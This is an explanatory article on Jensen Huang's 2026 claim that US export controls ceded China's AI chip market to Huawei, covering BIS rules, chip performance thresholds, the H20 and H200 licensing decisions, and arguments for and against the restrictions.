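# Jensen Huang's claim that US export bans handed China's AI chip market to Huawei

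## AI chips and the US rules on selling them to China

In May 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, told CNBC, Fox Business and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that US export bans had ended Nvidia's lead in China's AI chip market and helped its Chinese rival Huawei grow. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" that market to Huawei. His claim about the bans is disputed, partly because the US government had by then agreed to let Nvidia sell a strong chip in China again, while the Chinese government, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), had switched to encouraging the use of Chinese chips.

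Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, began in 1993 by making graphics chips for video games. It and its smaller American rival AMD now dominate AI chip sales in the United States and much of the world. Huang co-founded Nvidia and has run it ever since, except for 11 days in November 2026 between the announcement of his resignation and his reinstatement. He was reinstated at President Trump's behest, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is best known for phones and telecoms networks. Its AI chips are called Ascend.

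### What an AI chip needs

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results, trillions of times. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these calculations at once, while an AI accelerator, or AI chip, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Companies use accelerators for training, in which thousands of linked chips adjust a model's weights over weeks or months, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

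The arithmetic units sit idle unless numbers reach them in time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves much of that problem: it consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between the two. To write one word of an answer, a chip has to read through roughly all of a typical model's weights. Take a model with 70 billion weights that occupy one byte each, 70 gigabytes in all. A chip whose memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second can read the whole model about 69 times a second. At 2,000 gigabytes a second it manages about 29, however fast its arithmetic. (Serving many users at once spreads each reading over many conversations, and then arithmetic matters more.)

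Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Huawei has relied on foundries too. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the most advanced in mainland China is SMIC. Foundries buy their machines from a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and most HBM comes from South Korea. As ABC News noted, no single country can build an advanced AI chip on its own. This is why American rules can affect a chip that a Chinese company designs and a Taiwanese company makes.

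Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips, so moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, credits CUDA with winning Nvidia more than 90% of the world's AI computing market in earlier years. According to the article, AMD and Intel had respectable hardware but struggled to break into AI training without comparable software. The difficulty of switching could also work against Nvidia in China, because developers who have moved to Huawei's software have less reason to come back.

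### Huawei loses its suppliers

The first US measures targeted one company, Huawei. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the chip rules and grants licences, put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on a trade blacklist called the Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). The listing took effect on 16 May, and BIS later added 46 more affiliates. Anyone who wanted to send these companies an item subject to US export rules now had to get a licence first.

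That left a gap, because a chip from a foreign factory came under US rules only if its American content exceeded a certain percentage or if it was the direct product of certain American technology. According to reports cited by the law firm Paul Hastings, some of the chips that foundries were making for Huawei met neither test, so the foundries could keep making them. In May 2020, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei had stepped up an "indigenization effort" to get around the blacklisting, and that this effort still depended on American technology (statement reproduced by the law firm Alston & Bird, 2020). So within a year of the first restriction, the US government was saying that Huawei had responded by trying to replace American suppliers.

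BIS closed the gap on 15 May 2020 by extending the licence requirement to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign foundry had made with American equipment. In practice, this covered advanced chips from almost any foundry, including TSMC. BIS allowed a short period for delivering chips already in production, but TSMC shipped only 8.8 million of the 15 million phone processors that Huawei had ordered on TSMC's newest manufacturing process at the time, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. The rule also stopped TSMC from making Huawei's leading Ascend chip. In August, BIS restricted Huawei's purchases of chips that other companies had designed. To keep making advanced chips, Huawei would have to find a factory in China.

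### October 2022: a limit for the whole country

Two years later, BIS extended its controls from one company to all of China. Nvidia and AMD received notices limiting their exports in late August 2022, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) gave mainly military reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to track its own citizens. BIS also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down the barriers between civilian and military research and makes it harder to tell what a given product is for. That helps to explain why BIS set a technical limit and required a licence to send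 any chip above it to anyone in China, instead of just adding names to its list of forbidden customers. It told exporters to expect a refusal in most cases.

A chip fell under the 2022 limit only if it met two conditions at once. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a speed that matters when thousands of chips work on one model. It also had to score 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power that BIS has called total processing performance, or TPP, since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

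TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. A manufacturer's published speed therefore already includes the doubling, and multiplying it by the bit length gives the TPP. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits may do 600 trillion at 8 bits, and its TPP is 4,800 in both cases. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. BIS also disregards the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for its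 H200, for instance, but half of that comes from skipping zeros, so BIS counts 989 trillion.

Three Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the dispute. The A100, from 2020, was the standard chip for AI training when BIS was preparing its 2022 rule. The H20 and H200 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, and the H200 is much more powerful.

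| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory | Memory speed (GB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 80 GB | about 2,000 | 600 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 96 GB | about 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 141 GB | about 4,800 | 900 |

The A100 exceeded the computing limit by only 4%, and its link speed was exactly at the limit of 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have set both limits with that chip in mind. The H200 has more than three times the computing limit, and the H20 has about half.

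The rules covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by making a chip that failed either one. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and its TPP unchanged at 4,992. In 2023 Nvidia did the same to the A100's successor, the H100, and sold the result as the H800, which had about three times the A100's computing power. Slower links make training harder, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its widely admired V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

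### October 2023: closing the workaround

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition about link speed. Under the new rule, described in its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. The A800 and the H800 both exceeded that threshold, so both now needed one. BIS explained that chips under the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

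BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS wanted to prevent buyers from assembling many small chips that together had the power of one forbidden chip. If Nvidia had cut the A100's 826 square millimetres of silicon in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800. But with an area of 413 square millimetres, its density would be about 6.0, the same as the whole chip's. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, so the half-chip would need one.

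Exporters also had to notify the US government before shipping some chips below this limit to China. The government then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. Data-centre chips fell under this rule if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 falls just below both limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density is 2.9 on about 814 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia could design a chip so close to the limits because BIS publishes them as numbers, and because a chip company can switch off part of a working design. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic disabled. Nvidia had no reason to cut down the memory, since the limits on finished chips did not consider memory speed. The H20 therefore had less than half of the A100's computing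 power but twice its memory speed, which made it poor for training a large model but rather good for running one. With the 70-gigabyte model described earlier, it could read all the weights about 57 times a second, compared with 29 for the A100.

Under the 2023 rule, BIS also required a licence to sell restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Chinese companies could therefore no longer buy them freely through subsidiaries in other countries.

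An early version of Huang's argument appears in the same rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) replied to the 43 comments it had received on its 2022 limits. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantaged only American companies, and that it was keeping the rules as focused as it could. When another commenter asked for more time before new rules took effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key chipmaking machines.

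### Controls on making chips

Those machines come under a separate set of controls, and the difference matters for judging Huang's claim. A ban on Nvidia's chips should raise demand for Huawei's Ascend chips by removing a competitor from its home market, while a ban on chipmaking machines should make Ascend chips harder to produce, because Huawei's manufacturers need those machines. People often call both "export controls", which makes it easy to confuse arguments about one with arguments about the other.

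BIS has used both since 2022. Half of the October 2022 rule dealt with equipment for making advanced chips and with help from American citizens and companies to Chinese factories that make them. The stated aim was to limit China's ability to produce such chips. In October 2023 BIS added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Japan and the Netherlands, where the other leading toolmakers are based, introduced their own controls that year.

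In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, which covered all HBM then in production. The rule exempted memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing. Nvidia could therefore ship China the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM, but Huawei could not buy the same memory separately for its Ascend chips.

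In January 2025 BIS added another rule for foundries. They must now presume that any chip made with a fairly advanced process (16 or 14 nanometres or below, in the industry's labels for successive generations) is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption can be overcome if an approved designer vouches that the chip is not restricted, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The A100 has 54 billion. This makes it much harder for a Chinese company to have a powerful chip made abroad by lying about what it is for.

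### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, a little over a year after the H20's launch, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The government notified the company directly rather than publishing a new threshold, and it extended the requirement to other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, the two features Nvidia had left strong. The Nightly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI* reported that Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion hit on the chip, which it had designed to comply with the previous limits.

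That summer the US government reversed itself. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August the Trump administration agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue from the sales. The deal added a payment to a licensing decision that had until then been about security.

The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision in a bureau statement, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an argument similar to one Huang had long made.

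The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence, and the old limit of 4,800 still stands. But officials, who used to start from a presumption of denial, now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily for this review, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify, as the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

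To have an application judged this way, the exporter must meet a long list of conditions. It must show that the Chinese orders will not delay American customers' orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The total computing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received since that model went on sale. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, Chinese buyers could have up to half a million.

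Other conditions concern the buyers. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the security at the site that will hold them, and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. Because those customers can rent a data centre's computing power from anywhere, the exporter must also list any remote users the buyer intends to serve who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other named countries, or who belong to companies from those countries. The new policy does not help Chinese companies that want H200s for data centres outside China, because officials still apply a presumption of refusal to those applications.

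An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export, partly to check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has declared. Because the test must take place on US soil, chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan have to enter the United States on their way to China. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that Washington raised its tariff on chips in this performance range at the same time. An H200 that enters for testing incurs the tariff, which is how the government collects its 25%.

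BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. By mid-May 2026, when Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump, the US government had approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained banned. Huang told reporters that the Chinese government still had to decide how much of its home market it wanted to protect, according to TechCentral.ie.

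## Huang's argument that the bans helped Huawei

In the two weeks after the Beijing summit of mid-May 2026, Huang talked about China in at least four television interviews. In three of them he linked Huawei's growth to Nvidia's absence from China, but he was inconsistent about whether Nvidia had lost that market for good.

### The interviews of May 2026

Huang was most hopeful on Bloomberg Television, where he said that "over time the market will open", according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss expects Chinese market to re-open ‘over time’* (2026). He said he had not discussed the H200 directly with President Xi Jinping or Premier Li Qiang, though Trump "had some conversations with the leaders". There was no sign at that point that Chinese companies were buying the chip.

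He sounded gloomier on CNBC, which interviewed him after Nvidia published its results on 20 May. Quarterly revenue had risen 85% in a year, to $81.62 billion, even though the company was effectively shut out of China. According to CNBC's article, which Ubirata Online reproduced, Huang called Chinese demand "quite large" and Huawei "very, very strong". He said China's other chip companies were also doing well "because we've evacuated that market", and added, "We've really largely conceded that market to them." Some outlets took "them" to mean Huawei, as in OODA Loop's headline *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. But Huang had just mentioned the "local ecosystem of chip companies", so he may have meant Chinese chipmakers in general, and Nvidia could lose China without Huawei gaining most of that business.

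Huang also told CNBC that he had advised investors to "expect nothing" from China, although Nvidia "would be more than delighted to serve the market". This may be consistent with what he told Bloomberg. Nvidia had already dropped China from its financial forecasts in June 2025, so he may have meant "expect nothing" as cautious accounting for the coming quarters, whereas he gave no date for "over time".

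His strongest statement came on *Mornings with Maria*, a programme on Fox Business. The host, Maria Bartiromo, said critics think that selling advanced chips helps China catch up with the United States in AI, and perhaps overtake it. The alternative view, she said, is that China will get there anyway, and that blocking sales only speeds up the growth of companies like Huawei. Huang told her she had "summarized it really well". He said that the United States should lead in every part of the AI industry, and that China did not need Nvidia's chips because it "obviously has all the chips they need". He also said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and had begun exporting its technology. For national security purposes, he added, the Chinese had "more than ample… for their own needs".

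In that last remark, Huang did not say whether "all the chips they need" referred to China's armed forces and security services or to its whole AI industry. If he meant the military and security services, the claim is fairly modest. They probably need far fewer chips than the companies that train large models and run them for the public, so the Chinese government could supply them first even during a shortage. The claim would then be a direct reply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which gave mainly military reasons for its 2022 rule. If he meant the whole industry, the claim is much bigger. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told CNBC, since an industry that already had enough chips would offer Nvidia few new customers. His comment that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips suggests the broader meaning, while his comment about national security suggests the narrower one.

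CNA interviewed Huang in Taipei and broadcast the interview on 25 May. He said that when export controls shut Nvidia out of China, "it left a vacuum that the Chinese companies were able to fill", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*. Huang acknowledged that Nvidia's technology was still more advanced in some areas, but he expected Chinese companies to keep improving what they had. He said that Nvidia was "not stepping back from China" and could still support AI development there. He also predicted that China would be "everybody's greatest rival". CNA (2026) later described his tone during the Beijing trip as conciliatory and said he argued that the world's two largest economies should cooperate on AI.

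Huang told an American business channel that the sales were a way for the United States to win, and in Taipei he presented the same sales as Nvidia's contribution to AI in China. Both can be true, because a sale normally benefits the buyer as well as the seller, but supporters of the restrictions worry about the benefit to the buyer.

### How the argument works

Huang's comments in these interviews and over the previous year add up to a causal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

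1. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Chinese ones instead. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, Huang put the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion in 2026 and said customers there would spend the money elsewhere if American suppliers could not sell to them, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).
2. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain revenue, which they can spend on better chips. They also gain users, who find the faults in their products and learn to work with them.
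3. Developers adapt their software to run without CUDA. Nvidia's hold on its customers weakens even where its chips are faster.
4. Huawei, with better chips and more software to run on them, competes with American companies in other countries.

If Nvidia's share of a $50 billion market fell from 95% to 50%, as Huang said its share of the Chinese market had by May 2025, other suppliers would gain roughly $22.5 billion a year in sales. Only suppliers that could make enough chips would get those sales. Huang's argument is about demand, and he tends to speak of "export controls" as a single policy. But the controls on chipmaking machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to make enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

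In May 2025, Huang described another way the bans could have helped Huawei, saying they had spurred the Chinese into action on AI and supercomputing, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia could fill the vacuum it left by returning, but a company that has lost its supplier once may still want a domestic alternative in case it happens again. 凤凰网 reported that Chinese buyers used to choose the most powerful chip, but began to prefer chips with a dependable supply after Washington repeatedly changed its policy on the H20. It also reported that they showed little interest in the H200 even after it became legal to export. If that is right, lifting a ban would not fully undo its effects.

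The software part of the argument is probably the most important for Nvidia's long-term position. Nvidia can respond to a better Huawei chip with a better chip, but winning back developers would take longer. Huang has said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, so a Chinese alternative to CUDA would start with a very large pool of potential users.

DeepSeek originally trained its models on Nvidia chips, but from V4 onwards it has also supported Huawei's Ascend platform, according to 凤凰网. It still uses Nvidia but no longer relies solely on CUDA. Huang had warned that it would be a danger signal for Nvidia and the American technology industry if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's platform first. The order matters because engineers usually tune a model for the hardware they release it on. Anyone who wanted to run the newest DeepSeek model well, including users outside China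 who can download it, would then have a reason to own Ascend chips. 凤凰网 proposed a demanding test of whether Chinese chips had become competitive worldwide, which was whether foreign developers would choose them when no government policy pushed them to.

The argument also depends on how Huawei would have done if Nvidia had kept selling freely, which nobody can observe. Huang usually supports it by comparing Nvidia's position before and after the bans. But Huawei might have grown even without them, and Huang himself gave CNA two reasons to think so. He said that governments naturally want their own companies to succeed, and that China's large home market would continue to help its AI companies develop quickly. Showing that the bans helped Huawei would require evidence that they brought it customers, money or determination it would otherwise have lacked.

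### Huang's remedy

Huang wants the United States to sell AI chips as widely as possible, so that developers everywhere keep building on American technology. He told Fox Business that winning abroad would bring export revenue, taxes and jobs, and would "diffuse and spread the American technology stack around the world". The stack is the chips, programming tools and other software that an AI system runs on. He had said much the same on CNN in July 2025. The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* quotes him as wanting the American stack to be "the global standard", which he said required American companies to reach the world's AI developers, including those in China. The article also reports that he dismissed concerns that China's military would use Nvidia's chips.

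Huang often describes the AI industry as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He told CNA that Nvidia competes in only one part of it, and he said on Fox Business that the United States should lead in every layer. But selling chips to China could strengthen one American layer while weakening another. If Alibaba buys an H200, Nvidia gains a customer and Huawei may lose one, but Alibaba can then use the chip to train or run models that compete with American ones.

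How serious this conflict is depends on whether China really has all the chips it needs. If Alibaba could buy as many Ascend chips as it wanted, an H200 would mostly replace a sale by Huawei and give Alibaba only slightly more computing power. If Ascend chips are scarce, Alibaba can buy every one it can get and use the H200 as well, so the sale adds to China's total computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. Huang's case for selling is therefore strongest if Chinese chips are plentiful, but the Chinese government would then have the least reason to let Nvidia back in.

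By the time of the May interviews, Washington had tried a limited version of the remedy by licensing the H200 for selected Chinese customers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, according to a CNBC article citing Reuters. The weak response counts against the view that Washington only had to permit the sales. Huang can reply that the permission came too late, that buyers had no assurance it would last, and that Nvidia's best chips remained banned. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, according to 凤凰网.

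### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Huang was already making most of this argument in the spring of 2025, when Nvidia suddenly needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In early May he told CNBC that missing the Chinese market, which he expected to reach $50 billion within two or three years, would be a "tremendous loss" for an American company, and that access to it would create jobs in the United States. Fortune (2025), which reported the interview, noted that he had also warned that shutting out China could encourage "strategic competitors" such as Huawei.

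Two weeks later, at Computex, he said "Export control was a failure", according to Tom's Hardware. His main evidence was that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since President Joe Biden took office in 2021. Some officials in Washington accepted his case for selling more chips to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Advisor Perspectives, but he had not yet persuaded the government to relax the rules aimed at China.

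In October 2025 Huang told Citadel Securities, an American trading firm, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," he said, as Ma reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). Market researchers give different figures. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research put Nvidia's share for 2025 as a whole at 55%, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). In June 2026 Huang again told an interviewer, this time from the Associated Press, that before the ban "we had about 95% market share, and so we were competing just fine". In the same interview, published in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), he called Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants" and agreed that the United States must put national security first.

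In May 2025 Huang warned that American companies would lose business to Huawei if the restrictions continued. A year later he said this had largely happened, and that Huawei was now competing with American companies in other countries too. In 2025 he could blame Nvidia's absence from China on a ban that was still in force. By May 2026 the US government had approved the H200, but the customers had not come back, which Huang now explained by saying that China no longer needed Nvidia.

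Huang's 2026 position is harder to test than his 2025 one. The 2025 version implied fairly clearly that Nvidia would regain business if Washington let it sell competitive chips. Under the 2026 version, poor sales of a legal chip can count as further evidence that the bans did damage. That may well be correct, since lost customers don't always return. But sales could also be poor because the Chinese government is protecting Huawei for its own reasons, and Huang told Bloomberg that it was up to that government to decide how much of the market to protect.

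### Nvidia's interest, and Huang's resignation

Nvidia would profit directly from weaker restrictions. China once supplied at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to CNBC. Nvidia's May 2026 results showed that it can prosper without China, but a Chinese market worth $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, would equal about 15% of the worldwide quarterly revenue in those results. Nvidia would not win all of that money, but even half would give it a strong reason to lobby.

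This interest affects some of Huang's statements more than others. He had a reason to exaggerate Huawei's strength, even though chief executives don't usually praise a competitor or tell investors that they have lost a major market, because a strong Huawei makes the restrictions look pointless. Huawei's own founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more modest in June 2025, telling Chinese state media that the company's chips were a generation behind Nvidia's. The advice to "expect nothing" was also in Nvidia's interest, because uncertain sales left out of a forecast can only surprise investors pleasantly. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2025) that Huang was "10% politician, 90% CEO" and had to be careful with financial guidance because of China. Ives nevertheless agreed with him that the controls were a problem for the whole American industry and gave China an opportunity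 to catch up.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. US officials reportedly suspect a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company, of links to Chinese intelligence (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). Federal investigators have also examined whether Megaspeed sent advanced chips to China (BNN Bloomberg, *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled*, 2026). Nobody has publicly proven either suspicion or any wrongdoing by Huang. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had nothing showing Huang had broken the law. Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Its independent investigation continues, and Huang has promised to cooperate. Whatever the investigation finds, his claim about the Chinese market has to be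 judged on evidence about that market.

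## The case for keeping the restrictions

Supporters of the restrictions include members of both parties in Congress, former officials, researchers at several think tanks and some AI companies. They can accept that Nvidia has lost its business in China, because they don't think the policy was meant to protect it.

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, offers one of the most detailed defences of the restrictions, a policy he helped to run. According to CFR's *Chris McGuire*, he worked on technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council from 2022 to 2024 and coordinated government policy on AI and chips.

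### Computing power, not market share

McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the goal of the restrictions is to make it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale. Doing either takes enormous numbers of chips, so he measures success by total computing power, which is the power of each type of chip multiplied by the number of chips. In his view, China equals or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, but not in chips, which makes chips the obvious thing to withhold.

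For supporters of the restrictions, losing the Chinese market is an expected drawback of the policy. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026 that the AI race "is not simply about market share", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if there were no exports to China and no smuggling. The higher figure assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's newest chips, which the H200 does not support. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The Carnegie Endowment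 (2025) wrote that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand chips like the H200 or several million. It also argued that a lead in computing power tends to grow, because better AI products bring in revenue that can pay for more research.

This argument works only if computing power continues to decide who has the best models and the controls keep it from Chinese companies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes both. The London think tank calls the controls leaky, with smugglers reportedly sending chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. It also argues that developers can improve their models without more chips, as DeepSeek did through better memory management and AI-generated training data. It proposes adding other controls, including checks on who rents computing power through the cloud.

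Huang told the Senate hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The American lead must therefore be smaller than estimates that assume no smuggling.

The defenders have a better answer on algorithms. *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, argues that clever algorithms multiply computing power but can't replace it, and that researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. Even if DeepSeek's algorithms let it get by with less computing power, it would probably have done better with more.

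Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. That is a small gap given how much more computing power American labs have. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Stricter rules should widen the gap if that explanation is right, but if it is wrong, extra chips may matter less than defenders of the controls think.

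Some defenders of the controls claim only that they will delay China. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* says the controls "were never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely", but to prolong an American advantage during a critical period. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly concludes that they can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. The value of a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and military power by 2028, so it would accept large sacrifices for a lead of a year or two.

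### Whether Beijing needed a push

Huang says the bans drove China to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that China had made that decision long before. It points to a national chip investment fund set up in 2014 and to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015. Both came well before the US government blacklisted Huawei in 2019.

The Institute for Progress argues that the Chinese government would also keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever chips the US allowed to be exported, by telling organisations what to buy and limiting foreign chips in critical infrastructure. When it wrote this in December 2025, Chinese regulators had recently banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow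 China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

The Made in China 2025 plan does not show what companies would have bought without the export bans. Huang says Nvidia still had 95% of the Chinese market when Biden took office in 2021, more than five years after the plan was announced. To refute him, defenders of the restrictions would have to show that Beijing would have pushed companies away from Nvidia about as fast without the bans.

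Several researchers outside Nvidia think the bans sped up China's chip development. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* supports denying China the most advanced chip technology, yet describes China's "all-out effort" to develop its own as a response to the controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) is more critical. It agrees that advanced chips should stay out of Chinese military systems, but argues that effectively banning the H20 went too far. In its view, the ban encouraged Chinese self-sufficiency and cost American companies revenue they needed to develop their next products.

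In a later article about software, ITIF (2025) noted that Huawei's chips use CANN instead of Nvidia's CUDA, and that "once developers change, they may not want to switch back". ITIF therefore saw the H200 as a chance to keep Chinese developers on American technology, and wanted the Trump administration to negotiate for access to the Chinese market instead of demanding a share of the revenue. This is close to Huang's argument about developers. It could be right even if Beijing had always wanted its own chips, because the bans gave developers a reason to accept the inconvenience of switching.

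The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp in China's debate over the H200 that wanted to buy the most advanced chips available because it thought Chinese AI would otherwise suffer.

Poor sales of the H200 in 2026 support the Institute for Progress's claim that Beijing would protect Chinese chipmakers. They fit less well with McGuire's judgement in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because sales still stalled after Washington offered a much better chip. But Beijing made its choices after years of American restrictions, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done without those restrictions.

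### More chips for China, or fewer for Huawei

McGuire and the Institute for Progress think Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so H200s would add to China's computing power. McGuire writes that the controls on chipmaking machines have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020, and prevent it from making enough chips even at that level. Under generous assumptions about production, he expected Huawei to make about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He therefore sees Huawei's position as "evidence that the controls are working", whereas Huang thinks the company is flourishing because of them.

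McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, estimates that the January 2026 rule's cap of half the American total would allow around one million H200s. He calculates that they would add 250% to the computing power China could install that year using only its own chips. His figures imply a Chinese output equal to about 400,000 H200s:

1,000,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400,000

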